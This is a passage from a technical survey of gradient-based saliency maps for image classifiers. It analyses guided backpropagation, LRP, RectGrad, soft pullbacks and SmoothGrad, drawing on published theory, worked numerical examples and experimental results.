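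Deeper networks generally lose both properties. The rule then clips sums of signals, and how much it clips in one layer depends on which units are active in the layers above. When the gradient of a continuous function jumps at the edge of a linear region, the change must be perpendicular to that edge, and repeated clipping breaks this condition. A deep guided map is therefore not, in general, the gradient of any continuous function, whereas MoreauGrad is always the gradient of a surrogate function.

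### Why guided maps look like the photograph

Zeiler and Fergus noted that a DeconvNet reconstruction "resembles a small piece of the original input image". In one photograph of a car, the strongest feature they reconstructed was the text on the car, but covering parts of the image showed that the classifier was most sensitive to the wheel.

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, explain the resemblance with a network that has learned nothing. It has an input layer, a layer of N convolutional filters with ReLUs, and a fully connected layer that produces the logits. Every weight is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation c. For one patch y of the image, the guided map adds up

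Σ max(v(i), 0) · w(i) · 1[w(i)·y > 0], summed over i = 1 to N

where w(i) is a filter and v(i) is the weight from that filter, at that location, to the chosen class. The sum turns into a copy of the patch in three steps:

1. The condition w(i)·y > 0 keeps only filters that point to the same side as the patch. Their components at right angles to y are as often negative as positive and cancel out, while their components along y are all positive and add up. If we count the blocked filters as zeros, the average is c/√(2π) times y/‖y‖.
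2. The factor max(v(i), 0) is never negative and doesn't depend on the filter. Its average is also c/√(2π).
3. For large N, the sum therefore approaches N·c²/(2π) times y/‖y‖, which is the patch scaled to a standard length.

Together, the overlapping patches approximately reproduce the original image, with the contrast between patches evened out. The class affects the map only through max(v(i), 0), which has the same average for every class, so the map is the same for every class.

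The other two rules each lack one of the elements needed to recover the image. In the raw gradient, the factor is v(i), which averages to zero, so the copies of the patch cancel and leave noise. DeconvNet keeps the positive factor but not the condition on w(i)·y, so the filters cancel. Adding a max-pooling layer largely restores the condition, because the position with the highest value usually has w(i)·y > 0. DeconvNet then recovers the image, with some texture-like flaws.

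Recovery also requires small filters. For an average error of ε, the number of filters must be of the order of p/ε², where p is the number of weights per filter. With filters of 3 by 3 pixels in three colours and an error of 0.1, this is a few thousand at most. A fully connected unit that takes a whole 224 by 224 colour photograph as input has p = 150,528, so the same formula gives about 15 million units. In the experiments, a fully connected network with 4,096 hidden units produced only noise. Even when the image was shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, a network with 70,000 hidden units did not match a convolutional network with 64 filters.

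Nie and colleagues corrected their proof of the recovery theorem after Leon Sixt found an error in it. The new proof still contains a small mistake, because it assumes the rule projects a blocked filter onto the plane perpendicular to y, when the rule sets the filter to zero. The projected filter also averages to zero, so the result still holds.

### From random weights to trained ones

The argument changes little for deeper networks. Nie and colleagues show that in a deep random network the signals reaching the first hidden layer are still roughly independent with mean zero. Guided maps from an untrained VGG-16, a 16-layer image classifier, reproduced the photograph in fine detail.

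Training makes more difference, because trained filters no longer point in all directions. First-layer filters respond mostly to edges, so patches without edges activate few units and drop out of the map. Later convolutional layers remove more patches. The map then recovers only part of the image, showing outlines of the object with much of the background gone. A guided map of a trained network does more than detect edges, since it drops background edges that a simple edge detector would keep.

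To explain why this picture is the same for every class, Nie and colleagues argue that all units in the first fully connected layer send nearly the same map down to the input. They support this by showing that the incoming weights of two such units have similar histograms. A histogram doesn't record which weight belongs to which input, however, so two units could have identical histograms and respond to different parts of the image. For trained networks the case rests on experiments:

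- On 10,000 ImageNet images, they computed maps for two randomly chosen classes per image in a trained VGG-16. The two guided maps were far closer to each other than the two raw gradients.
- An invisible change to a photograph of a panda made the network label it a busby, a kind of fur hat. The raw gradient changed greatly and the guided map hardly at all.
- Guided maps looked almost the same whether the fully connected layers had trained or random weights, although these layers make the final decision.

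Sarpong and Commey accordingly list failing such a sanity check as the typical failure of methods that modify the backward rule.

### Why later layers can stop mattering

Some backward rules lose the class in a different way. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, studied rules that pass down only positive contributions. One is the z⁺-rule, used in a common version of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a method that divides the output score among the units of each lower layer in turn. Under the z⁺-rule, the share of unit j's score that goes to unit i below it is

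max(w(i,j)·h(i), 0) / Σ max(w(k,j)·h(k), 0), summed over all units k in the lower layer

where h is a lower unit's activation and w its weight. The shares for one layer form a matrix with no negative entries, and the finished map is the product of all these matrices applied to the score at the top.

Such products tend to forget what they started from. Suppose that every layer has the matrix with columns (2, 1) and (1, 2), and that two classes send down completely different signals, (1, 0) and (0, 1). The cosine similarity, which is 1 for two signals with the same direction, rises quickly:

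| Layers passed | Signal of one class | Signal of the other | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| 1 | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | 0.800 |
| 2 | (5, 4) | (4, 5) | 0.976 |
| 3 | (14, 13) | (13, 14) | 0.997 |

Multiplying by a non-negative matrix mixes its columns in non-negative proportions, so the result lies in the cone between the columns, and each further layer narrows the cone. In the limit, the product is a rank-one matrix c·γᵀ, where c and γ are fixed vectors. For any signal v that starts at the top, the map is then c times the number γ·v, and scaling the heatmap for display removes that number. Sixt and colleagues prove this for non-negative matrices that converge to a limit, provided the limit has no zero column and no two columns at right angles.

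Negative entries can prevent the collapse. If each layer's matrix has columns (2, 1) and (−1, 2), the two signals stay at right angles through any number of layers. The true gradient's matrices contain negative entries, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. The theorem doesn't apply to guided backpropagation or RectGrad either, because both use the network's actual weights, including negative ones, and clip the signal, which makes the backward pass nonlinear. For guided backpropagation, Sixt and colleagues rely on Nie and colleagues' theory.

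They tested both kinds of rule on 200 images per network by replacing the signal at an upper layer with random vectors and measuring how similar the resulting signals became on the way down. With nearly every modified rule, the similarity rose to at least 0.99 in VGG-16 and ResNet-50, a 50-layer classifier. Even in a six-layer network, the median similarity for the z⁺-rule was above 0.999999. They also compared the map for the correct class with the map for a random class. The SSIM between the two maps was close to 1 for the methods that collapse and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the rest. RectGrad's SSIM is somewhat inflated because they kept only the top 2% of signals at each layer, and blank areas raise SSIM.

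The two exceptions help identify the cause. One was a version of LRP that equals the gradient times the input in ordinary ReLU networks. The other was DeepLIFT, which passes down differences from a reference input and keeps positive and negative contributions separate, but lets each influence the other. When Sixt and colleagues removed this influence, DeepLIFT collapsed as well. This is good evidence that the interaction between positive and negative signals carries class information down to the input.

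### Does any class information survive?

Gu and Tresp (2019), in *Saliency Methods for Explaining Adversarial Attacks*, dispute the claim that guided maps carry no class information. For photographs containing objects of several classes, they compared the guided maps for two of those classes. The maps had almost exactly the same pattern of zeros, as Nie and colleagues would predict, but before scaling, their average values differed by up to 80% of the larger average.

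This difference is weaker evidence than it looks, because a difference in averages may reflect only how strongly the network responds to each class, not where the evidence for that class is. In the example, the guided maps (2, 2, 0) and (1, 1, 0) have averages that differ by 50%, but they mark the same features in the same proportions.

Gu and Tresp's second result is more convincing. They scaled two maps to the same total in each colour channel, subtracted one from the other and kept the positive part. If the maps differ only in strength, as those of f and g do, the result is a blank image. On photographs that an attacker had altered to cause misclassification, the subtraction left visible regions, and disturbing the marked pixels restored the correct label more often than disturbing the pixels marked by other methods. So guided maps of trained networks keep some information about where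 the evidence for a class lies, but one has to compare two maps to see it, and people usually publish only one.

The claim that RectGrad is class-sensitive rests on similar attacks. Kim and colleagues compared RectGrad's maps for original and attacked photographs, and the map changed along with the predicted class, except in some pairs. They add that the recovery theorem doesn't cover RectGrad, because the product a·R doesn't follow a normal distribution and the threshold varies from layer to layer.

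Neither argument is strong. An attack changes both the image and the class, so a changed map may only reflect a different pattern of active units. Judging such pairs by eye has also given inconsistent results. Nie and colleagues saw the raw gradient change greatly under attack, while Gu and Tresp reported that the maps from every existing method they tried looked the same. Sixt and colleagues ran a cleaner test by keeping the image fixed and changing only the class, and found that RectGrad is among the methods that ignore later layers.

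*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2025) proves that guided backpropagation, RectGrad and the z⁺-rule all recover the input image under certain assumptions about the weights. All three methods block signals that would pull the map away from the pattern of activations in the layer below, so the map lines up with the activations layer by layer and finally with the image. The proof needs weights that point equally in all directions, but they don't have to be normally distributed. In an untrained VGG-16, weights drawn from a ring gave maps that matched the image about as well as normally distributed weights did. Weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, which favour some directions, did much worse, as the theory predicts.

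Zheng and colleagues also show that the insensitivity to later layers has limits. Replacing those layers' weights with random ones barely changed the maps, but deleting almost all of the weights changed them markedly. They suggest reading a guided map as a picture of the information the network used, instead of a score for each pixel. To test this reading, they fed guided maps back into a classifier as if they were images. The network's label for the original photograph was more likely to be correct when it responded similarly to the photograph and the map.

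A guided map shows which details got through the convolutional layers, but it doesn't reliably show which of those details favoured one class over another.

### Softening the gates

A backward rule can also depart from the chain rule without discarding negative signals. Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, propose semantic pullbacks, which replace the ReLU's on-off gate with a gradual one on the backward pass only:

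signal passed down = Φ(z/τ)·R

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and τ is now a temperature that sets how gradual the gate is. If small changes to the image add normally distributed noise with standard deviation τ to z, then Φ(z/τ) is the probability that the ReLU is on. The method also softens max-pooling, so that the position with the largest value no longer receives the whole signal.

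With τ = 0.6, the value they use, the gates in the example are about 1.00, 0.95 and 0.05, and the map for f is (2.19, −0.86, 2.86). Its distance from the raw gradient is 0.28, compared with 4.24 for the guided map, and it keeps the raw gradient's signs and feature order. The increase for x1 comes from the third ReLU, whose effect the raw gradient misses, so this edit moves the map away from the gradient and towards what the model does. For a network with one hidden layer, the softened map is the exact gradient of a surrogate model whose ReLUs have rounded corners.

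Satkiewicz and colleagues tested three uses of this rule against the matching gradient methods: a single backward pass, an average over noisy copies of the image as in SmoothGrad, and an "ascent" that changes the image in five steps and uses the total change as the map. They also tested a variant that adds noise to the network's weights. The table gives average scores for ResNet-50 on 1,000 ImageNet images, except for Focus, which uses mosaics of several images and measures how much of the map falls on the images of the right class. Faithfulness correlation compares the map's scores for removed patches with the resulting change in output. Max sensitivity is the largest change in the map when the image changes slightly. Random logit measures how similar the maps for different classes are.

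| Map | Infidelity (lower is better) | Focus (higher is better) | Faithfulness correlation (higher is better) | Max sensitivity (lower is better) | Random logit (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 83.3 | 0.634 | 0.241 | 0.952 | 0.032 |
| Soft pullback | 6.0 | 0.746 | 0.389 | 0.119 | 0.062 |
| SmoothGrad | 66.9 | 0.640 | 0.331 | 0.639 | 0.024 |
| SmoothGrad with soft pullbacks | 8.1 | 0.713 | 0.326 | 0.220 | 0.065 |
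| Gradient ascent | 29.5 | 0.584 | 0.278 | 1.267 | 0.002 |
| Pullback ascent | 5.4 | 0.726 | 0.382 | 0.244 | 0.212 |

Pullbacks scored better in 46 of 60 comparisons across three networks, four pairs of methods and five measures. They scored worse in 7, and the other 7 were unclear. They scored better in every comparison on infidelity and Focus. The results were weaker on a transformer, a network built on attention layers, where pullbacks scored better in 13 of 20.

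For small changes within one linear region, an unscaled raw gradient has an infidelity of exactly zero, so a score of 83.3 means that the test either changed the images enough to cross into other regions or rescaled the maps first. If the changes were large, the result supports the idea that softened gates capture how the model behaves further from the input. If the maps were rescaled, some of the gap may come from the size of the maps' values rather than from which pixels they mark.

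Random logit most directly tests for the fault that ruined guided backpropagation, but it is not among the five measures in that count. On ResNet-50, all four pullback methods scored worse on it than their gradient counterparts, pullback ascent by a wide margin. Satkiewicz and colleagues reply that different classes share visual features, which the ascent can reuse, and their pictures do show recognisable features of whichever class they chose. The single-pass score is low, at 0.062, but it is the absolute value of an average, so positive and negative similarities can cancel. The individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.42, compared with 0.23 for the raw gradient, so the softened maps for two classes may still be very similar on some images.

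## SmoothGrad: averaging gradients over noisy copies of the input

SmoothGrad averages the ordinary gradients at many noisy copies of an image, without changing the backward pass. Smilkov and colleagues reasoned that if the sharp fluctuations in a pixel's derivatives are meaningless, this average should describe the network better than the gradient at any single point.

The method has three steps:

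1. Draw n noise images, with each colour value taken independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.
2. Add each noise image to the photograph and compute the raw gradient of the class's logit there.
3. Average the n gradients, keeping their signs.

Absolute values and the cap at the 99th percentile apply only when the finished map is displayed. Smilkov and colleagues recommend a σ of 10 to 20% of the range between the darkest and brightest pixel values, and they saw little change in the maps beyond 50 copies. They chose both numbers by eye and found that the best noise level varied from image to image. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* still used 10% noise and 50 copies in 2025.

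The original evidence for the method was also visual. Smilkov and colleagues inspected 200 random images and found the SmoothGrad maps consistently more coherent than raw gradients or integrated gradients, especially for objects on a plain background. In pictures of two objects, the maps for the two classes also separated the objects better. They admitted that the noise might simply affect some textures more than others.

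### The exact gradient of a blurred model

Define a new function whose value at x is the average output of the model over all noisy copies of x:

f_σ(x) = E[f(x + ε)], where ε is normal noise with standard deviation σ

This is the convolution of f with a Gaussian, the same operation that blurs a photograph, except that it blurs the model's output across the space of possible images. Now move x by a small step. Every noisy copy moves by the same step, so the change in f_σ is the average of the changes in f at the copies. Dividing by the size of the step and letting it shrink gives

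∇f_σ(x) = E[∇f(x + ε)]

The right-hand side is the average that SmoothGrad estimates. According to Sarpong and Commey, the derivative and the average can be swapped if f is locally integrable and its gradient grows no faster than a polynomial. A ReLU network is continuous and has finitely many slopes, so it meets both conditions.

With unlimited copies, a SmoothGrad map is the exact gradient of the surrogate f_σ but only approximately describes f. The surrogate has no corners, and it approaches f everywhere as σ shrinks to zero, as *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) notes.

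There is another way to write the same map. We can let the derivative fall on the Gaussian instead of on f, which gives

∇f_σ(x) = E[ε·f(x + ε)]/σ²

This formula, a case of Stein's lemma, multiplies each noise vector by the output it produced and averages the products, so it contains no gradient of f. In *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021) used it to connect SmoothGrad with LIME, which explains a model by fitting a simple one to its outputs near an input. They proved that SmoothGrad, with unlimited copies, equals the slopes of the linear function that best fits f over the noisy copies. It follows that no map has a lower infidelity than this one when the infidelity test draws its nudges from the same noise. The map therefore describes the original model, but as an average trend across a neighbourhood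 of x, not the slope at x.

### The example with σ = 1

For the three-feature network, we can calculate the average exactly. Each ReLU has a slope of 1 when it is on and 0 when it is off, so its average slope is the probability that it is on. With noise of standard deviation 1 on each feature around x = (1, 1, 0), and Φ again the cumulative normal distribution:

- The ReLU on x1 + x2 receives 2 at x. Its input carries two independent noises, with a combined standard deviation of √2, so it is on with probability Φ(2/√2) = 0.921.
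- The ReLU on x2 − x3 receives 1, with the same combined noise, so it is on with probability Φ(1/√2) = 0.760.
- The ReLU on x1 − 2 receives −1, with a noise of 1. It is off at x but on in a share Φ(−1) = 0.159 of the copies.

Multiplying by the weights gives the map:

- x1 receives 2·0.921 + 4·0.159 = 2.48.
- x2 receives 2·0.921 − 3·0.760 = −0.44.
- x3 receives 3·0.760 = 2.28.

The raw gradient was (2, −1, 3), so x3 ranked first. After smoothing, x1 ranks first because the third ReLU contributes 0.63 to its score. Without that contribution, x1 would score 1.84 and x3 would still rank first.

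The L2 distance between the two maps is 1.03. Whether smoothing makes the map more faithful depends on the size of the input changes we care about. Raising x1 from 1 to 3 raises f by 8. The raw gradient predicts a rise of 4 and SmoothGrad a rise of 4.95, which is closer. But raising x2 by 0.1 lowers f by 0.1, exactly as the raw gradient predicts, while SmoothGrad predicts a fall of only 0.044. The surrogate also has a different score at x, about 0.83 instead of 1.

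In a network with one hidden layer, SmoothGrad is the same calculation as the soft-gate rule of Satkiewicz and colleagues, with each gate's temperature set to σ times the length of the unit's weight vector. The two differ in deeper networks because the noise makes gates in different layers switch on and off in a correlated way, so the average of their product no longer equals the product of their averages.

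### Absolute values, squares and variances

Several variants use SmoothGrad's name or add the same kind of noise but compute something else. One takes the absolute value of each noisy copy's gradient before averaging. Sarpong and Commey define SmoothGrad this way, then point out that the result no longer matches the gradient of the blurred model, because the average of absolute values is not the absolute value of the average.

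In the example, averaging absolute values instead of signed ones affects only x2. Its derivative is −1 in about 73% of the copies, 2 in 19%, −3 in 3% and 0 in the rest. The signed average has a size of only 0.44 because positive and negative values partly cancel, while the average of absolute values is 1.21. The resulting map, (2.48, 1.21, 2.28), is not the gradient of any smooth function. If it were, the score of x3 would change with x2 at the same rate as the score of x2 changes with x3, but the rates are 0.66 and 0.12.

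The order of operations also matters for squaring, and papers differ on whether to square before or after averaging. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) defines SmoothGrad-Squared as the square of the average. This ranks features exactly as the absolute value of a SmoothGrad map does, so it changes only the contrast. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) squares each gradient before averaging, as Levine and colleagues did in their dense variant. That can change the ranking, so anyone reading a retraining test of "SmoothGrad-Squared" has to check which definition it used.

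VarGrad takes the variance of the gradients over the noisy copies instead of their average. *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative* (2018) writes it as the average of the squares minus the square of the average, so the two squared maps differ by exactly VarGrad:

| Map for f at σ = 1 | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed average (SmoothGrad) | 2.48 | −0.44 | 2.28 |
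| Average of absolute values | 2.48 | 1.21 | 2.28 |
| Square of the signed average | 6.14 | 0.19 | 5.20 |
| Average of the squares | 8.76 | 1.78 | 6.84 |
| Variance (VarGrad) | 2.62 | 1.59 | 1.64 |

VarGrad marks features whose slope varies nearby, which are not necessarily the features the output depends on. Adebayo and colleagues cite a proof that VarGrad is independent of the gradient and reflects only higher-order derivatives. In a linear model, each feature's slope is the same at every copy, so VarGrad gives every feature a score of zero, however large its weight. In the example, VarGrad scores x2 and x3 almost equally, although x3's SmoothGrad score is five times that of x2.

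### How many copies are enough

The average equals the gradient of the blurred model only with unlimited noisy copies, and a real map uses a few dozen. The sampling error falls as one over the square root of the number of copies, so halving the error takes four times as many copies. *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan, 2025) derives this rate for averages of gradients and of LRP maps. The constant multiplying the rate grows with the size of the network's weights for gradients, but not for one version of LRP.

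Agarwal and colleagues prove a matching guarantee. To bring a map within a distance e of its limit with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to use

n ≥ C·(G/e)²·ln(d/δ)

copies, where G is the largest length the gradient can have, d the number of features and C a fixed constant. The number of features enters only through a logarithm, which is good news for images. In their experiments, SmoothGrad needed only 100 to 200 copies, far fewer than the theory requires. But those networks had ten units per hidden layer and at most 15 input features, so the result says little about photograph classifiers.

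*SAM* (2020) compared maps made from 50 noisy copies of a photograph with maps of the same photograph made from 100, 200, 500 and 800 copies. The maps were nearly identical for networks trained to resist adversarial attacks, but agreed less on all three similarity measures for ordinary networks. A map from 50 copies may therefore look finished even though its scores would still change with more copies.

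The ranking of features can take especially many copies to stabilize. In the example, x1 leads x3 by 0.20 on average, but the difference between their derivatives has a standard deviation of about 1.98 from copy to copy. With 50 copies, the standard error is 0.28, which is larger than the lead. In about a quarter of runs, x1 would not rank above x3. Reducing that to one run in twenty takes about 280 copies.

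Averaging over more copies requires more backward passes. In *Smoothed Differentiation Efficiently Mitigates Shattered Gradients in Explanations*, Hill, McKee and colleagues (2025) present SmoothDiff, which aims to avoid this extra computation. It breaks the average gradient into average slopes across the network and concentrates on the nonlinear units, which cause the fluctuations. They report a speedup of more than a hundredfold. Such a decomposition is generally approximate, because units in different layers switch together.

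Averaging more copies cannot remove an error caused by the noise itself. A black pixel has the lowest valid value, so half of its noisy copies fall outside the valid range. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes much of the grain that remains in SmoothGrad maps to these out-of-range samples, and puts their share as high as 12.62%. It adapts the sampling to the valid range. Even with out-of-range samples, the averaged map is still the exact gradient of f_σ, but f_σ then depends partly on how the network responds to invalid images.

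### Steadier maps, further from the gradient

Blurring limits how fast a map can change as the input changes. If the gradient of f is never longer than G, moving the input by a distance d moves the SmoothGrad map by at most d·G/σ. Agarwal and colleagues give a limit half as large, G/(2σ) per unit of distance, which is too low. For example, the slope of f(x) = |x| never exceeds 1 in size, so their limit would be 0.5/σ, but the smoothed slope, 2Φ(x/σ) − 1, changes at a rate of 0.80/σ at zero. The correct limit appears in a proof in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* (Ye and Farnia, 2025).

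Their main subject is a different kind of steadiness: whether a second network, trained on different data, would give the same map for the same image. They define two errors. Write M_S(x, y) for the map of class y at input x from a network trained on the set S, and M̄(x, y) for the average map over all possible training sets of that size and all runs of the training algorithm. The stability error is

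the largest value, over S, S′, x and y, of E[ ‖M_S − M̄‖ − ‖M_S′ − M̄‖ ]

where S and S′ differ in a single example and E averages over the randomness of training. The fidelity error is

the largest value, over S, x and y, of E‖ E_z[M_S(x + z, y)] − M_S(x, y) ‖

where z is the added noise. This is an L2 measure of fidelity to the gradient.

Stein's lemma explains why smoothing should help stability. A ramp and a fine staircase can have nearly the same height everywhere and completely different slopes, and two networks can likewise agree on their outputs and disagree on their gradients. But a SmoothGrad map depends on outputs alone. For two networks f and h, the proof shows in effect that

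‖∇f_σ(x) − ∇h_σ(x)‖ ≤ (1/σ)·√E[(f(x + ε) − h(x + ε))²]

If the two outputs typically differ by 0.1 over the noisy copies and σ is 1, the maps can be at most 0.1 apart.

From this, Ye and Farnia derive an upper bound on the stability error that shrinks as σ grows. They assume that the training loss is smooth in the weights, that the step size at step t is at most c/t, and that SmoothGrad rescales each noisy input to keep its length below a fixed bound, which the ordinary version does not do. The paper's introduction describes the gain as a factor of 1/σ, but in the theorem σ enters as 1/σ raised to the power 1/(βc + 1), where β measures how sharply the loss curves, so the guaranteed gain is smaller.

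### The bound on fidelity

For the fidelity error, Ye and Farnia prove the limit

fidelity error ≤ Λ·σ·√m

where m is the number of input features. The average length of the noise vector is at most σ√m, and Λ limits how much the gradient can change per unit of distance. For a network with k layers whose weight matrices have norms of at most B1, …, Bk, write P(i) for the product of the first i of these numbers. Then Λ is P(k) times the sum P(1) + … + P(k − 1).

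The proof needs an activation function whose slope changes gradually. A ReLU's slope jumps from 0 to 1, and for ReLU networks the limit Λσ√m itself fails, not just the proof. In the example network, at x = (1, 1, x3) with x3 slightly below 1, the second ReLU is barely on and the raw gradient is (2, −1, 3). Small noise that is still much larger than the gap 1 − x3 switches that ReLU off in half of the copies, so SmoothGrad gives (2, 0.5, 1.5). If x3 is always close enough to 1, the distance between the two gradients stays at 2.12 however small σ becomes, whereas Λσ√m goes to zero. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* points out that many recent networks use GELU or SiLU, rounded activations whose slopes do change gradually.

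Even where it holds, the limit is too loose to predict how far apart two maps are. A gradient in such a network can never be longer than P(k), so two maps can never be more than 2·P(k) apart. For a photograph with 150,528 colour values between 0 and 1 and noise of 15%, σ√m is about 58. If every norm bound is at least 1, the limit is then at least 58·P(k), or 29 times the largest possible distance. An upper limit that grows with σ also doesn't prove that the error grows, so we need the experiments to show that.

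### Two networks, one image

Retraining a network for every change of a single training example would take too much computation, so Ye and Farnia instead trained pairs of networks on two disjoint sets of images. They defined the stability error as the average L2 distance between the pair's maps, and the fidelity error as the average distance between each network's smoothed and unsmoothed maps. The stability error fell and the fidelity error rose steadily as σ increased, both on CIFAR-10 with 34-layer ResNets and on ImageNet with 50-layer ResNets.

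They also compared maps for 512 ImageNet test images by SSIM and by the overlap of the 500 highest-scoring pixels, which is the number of pixels marked in both maps divided by the number marked in either. SmoothGrad averaged gradients over 100 copies of each image, with 15% noise. The table gives the results for the raw gradient and SmoothGrad. In the top row, the two networks were trained on separate sets of 500,000 images. Swin-T is a transformer and ConvNeXt-T is a recent convolutional network.

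| What differs between the networks | SSIM, raw | SSIM, smoothed | Top-500 overlap, raw | Top-500 overlap, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training images (two ResNet50s) | 0.163 | 0.227 | 0.061 | 0.122 |
| Training recipe (two ResNet50s) | 0.150 | 0.179 | 0.050 | 0.092 |
| ResNet34 and ResNet50 | 0.141 | 0.180 | 0.053 | 0.112 |
| ResNet50 and Swin-T | 0.095 | 0.140 | 0.025 | 0.068 |
| ResNet50 and ConvNeXt-T | 0.102 | 0.167 | 0.035 | 0.079 |
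| Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T | 0.201 | 0.201 | 0.047 | 0.100 |

The overlap roughly doubled in most rows but started very low. An overlap of 0.061 means that the two maps shared about 57 of their 500 top pixels, and 0.122 means about 109. Two random selections would share about 5. Even after smoothing, nearly four in five of one network's top 500 pixels were missing from the other's top 500, although the two networks had the same architecture and task.

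Smoothing other kinds of map also raised the overlap in every comparison, but SSIM fell slightly in two cases, including Grad-CAM, which makes coarse, blocky maps from a late layer. Before smoothing, the Grad-CAM maps had an SSIM of 0.872 but an overlap of only 0.110, another sign that SSIM can be high when maps share only a general look.

### Does the error fall because the maps shrink?

The L2 stability error can also fall simply because smoothing shortens the maps, since L2 distance depends on scale and Ye and Farnia's formula does not rescale the maps to a common length. Averaging gradients that point in different directions gives a shorter vector, and in the example the map's length drops from 3.74 to 3.40. *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models* (2026) states this as a theorem about Gaussian smoothing in general.

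Their theory has the same weakness. With the inputs rescaled, the network's outputs are bounded, and the step that limits the difference between two smoothed maps also limits the length of each map to a constant divided by σ. As σ grows, both maps shrink to zero, so the difference between them does too.

Some of the measured fall in stability error is therefore probably due to shrinkage, though the published distances don't separate this from real gains in stability. Shrinkage can't explain all of the improvement, because top-k overlap ignores scale and still doubled. Ye and Farnia also report that SSIM and overlap improved most at a suitable σ, whereas the L2 error kept falling as σ increased. Dividing each map by its length before measuring the distance would show how much of the improvement is not due to shrinkage.

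### Debugging a model or learning about the data

Ye and Farnia argue that the right amount of smoothing depends on what the map is for. An engineer may want to know why one particular network labelled a gas pump "tricycle". If a second network would have given a different map, smoothing away that difference hides part of the answer. Ye and Farnia recommend fidelity for this use.

Other people use a network to study the world. Ye and Farnia cite researchers who used saliency maps to find which part of a retinal photograph relates to anaemia. A doctor who draws a conclusion about anaemia from such a map needs a network trained on other patients to produce the same map, so Ye and Farnia recommend stability for this use.

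The advice about debugging needs a qualification, because fidelity to the gradient is useful only when the engineer is asking about very small changes to the image. Removing the person beside the gas pump is a large change that crosses many linear regions, and a smoothed map may predict its effect better, as it did for the larger change in x1.

Stability also has limits as a guide to the data. If huskies appear on snow in every training set, every network may mark the snow, and the map will be perfectly stable but show how people photograph huskies rather than what huskies look like. There are also other ways to get a stable map. Ye and Farnia mention a 2023 proposal by Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand to average over many separately trained networks, which removes the random effects of training without blurring the model around the input. This requires training all those networks, while SmoothGrad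 needs only one.

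## Filtering fine detail out of the map

SmoothGrad removes grain by averaging gradients over many inputs. Blurring a single gradient as if it were a picture also removes grain, and takes less computation. But blurring removes all fine detail, whether it comes from a quirk of the pooling layers or from the fur texture that a classifier uses to recognise a dog. To judge this edit, we need to know what the fine detail in a raw gradient is.

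### What a low-pass filter removes

Any map is a sum of waves that run across the image. A wave's spatial frequency is the number of cycles it completes from one edge to the other. Low frequencies make broad patches, and the highest frequency alternates from one pixel to the next. For example, a row of four pixels with the scores (5, 1, 3, −1) is the sum of three parts:

- a flat part, (2, 2, 2, 2)
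- a wave with one cycle, (1, 1, −1, −1)
- a wave with two cycles, (2, −2, 2, −2)

A low-pass filter finds these waves with a Fourier transform, deletes those above a cutoff frequency and adds up the rest. Deleting the two-cycle wave here gives (3, 3, 1, 1). The second pixel now has the same value as the first, although its slope was originally a fifth as large, and the fourth pixel's value has changed sign.

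The filtered map still has an exact meaning. It predicts the same effect on the output as the raw gradient for any small image change that contains only the remaining waves, and no effect for one that contains only deleted waves. For example, both maps predict that raising all four pixels by 0.1 raises the output by 0.8. The raw gradient also predicts a rise of 0.8 from adding the striped pattern (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1), but the filtered map predicts no change.

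A filtered map can therefore show how a model responds to broad changes, but it misses any response to fine texture. For example, a linear model with weights (1, −1, 1, −1) detects only stripes, and its filtered map is blank. SmoothGrad would leave the unfiltered map unchanged, because the gradient is the same at every noisy copy of the input.

Researchers also call SmoothGrad a low-pass filter, but here frequency means how quickly the output rises and falls as one pixel's value changes. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour, 2025) analyses this kind of frequency. Suppose the output depends on a pixel's value x as sin(x) + 0.1·sin(50x). The ripple is a tenth as high as the main wave, but its slope reaches 5 while the main wave's reaches only 1, because differentiation multiplies each wave by its frequency. Averaging the slope over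 noise with σ = 0.1 almost erases the ripple's contribution and keeps 99.5% of the main wave's.

### Is the grain noise?

Smilkov and colleagues presented their explanation of the grain as a conjecture and asked for evidence for or against it. Later experiments traced part of the grain to the architecture of image classifiers. In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2024) measured the gradient's fine detail at every layer as it passed backwards through ResNet50 and VGG-16. The fine detail increased sharply at each max-pooling layer, where a checkerboard pattern appeared.

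The backward rule for pooling explains the pattern. If a backward signal of 4 reaches a max-pooling layer with patches of 2 by 2 pixels, one position receives 4 and the other three receive 0. Average pooling would give each position 1. When Muzellec and colleagues switched to average pooling, the gradients had much less fine detail. Untrained networks showed nearly the same jumps as trained ones, so training did not cause them. Strided convolutions, which skip positions as they move across the image, may add more jumps. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024) also traces noise in saliency maps to downsampling in convolutional networks.

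Another part of the gradient depends on chance events in training. Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, trained 30 copies of an 18-layer ResNet on ImageNette. The copies differed only in their random starting weights and the random choices in training, and all reached 87 to 89% accuracy. For each image, they divided the length of the average gradient across the networks by the length of the vector of pixel-wise standard deviations. This signal-to-noise ratio averaged 0.59. The squared length of a single network's gradient is, on average, the sum of the squares of these two lengths, so only about 26% of it comes from the average gradient, the part that all the networks share.

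But Woerl and colleagues also found broad differences between maps, which a low-pass filter would not remove. In one photograph of a golf ball, the regions highlighted in two networks' maps hardly overlapped.

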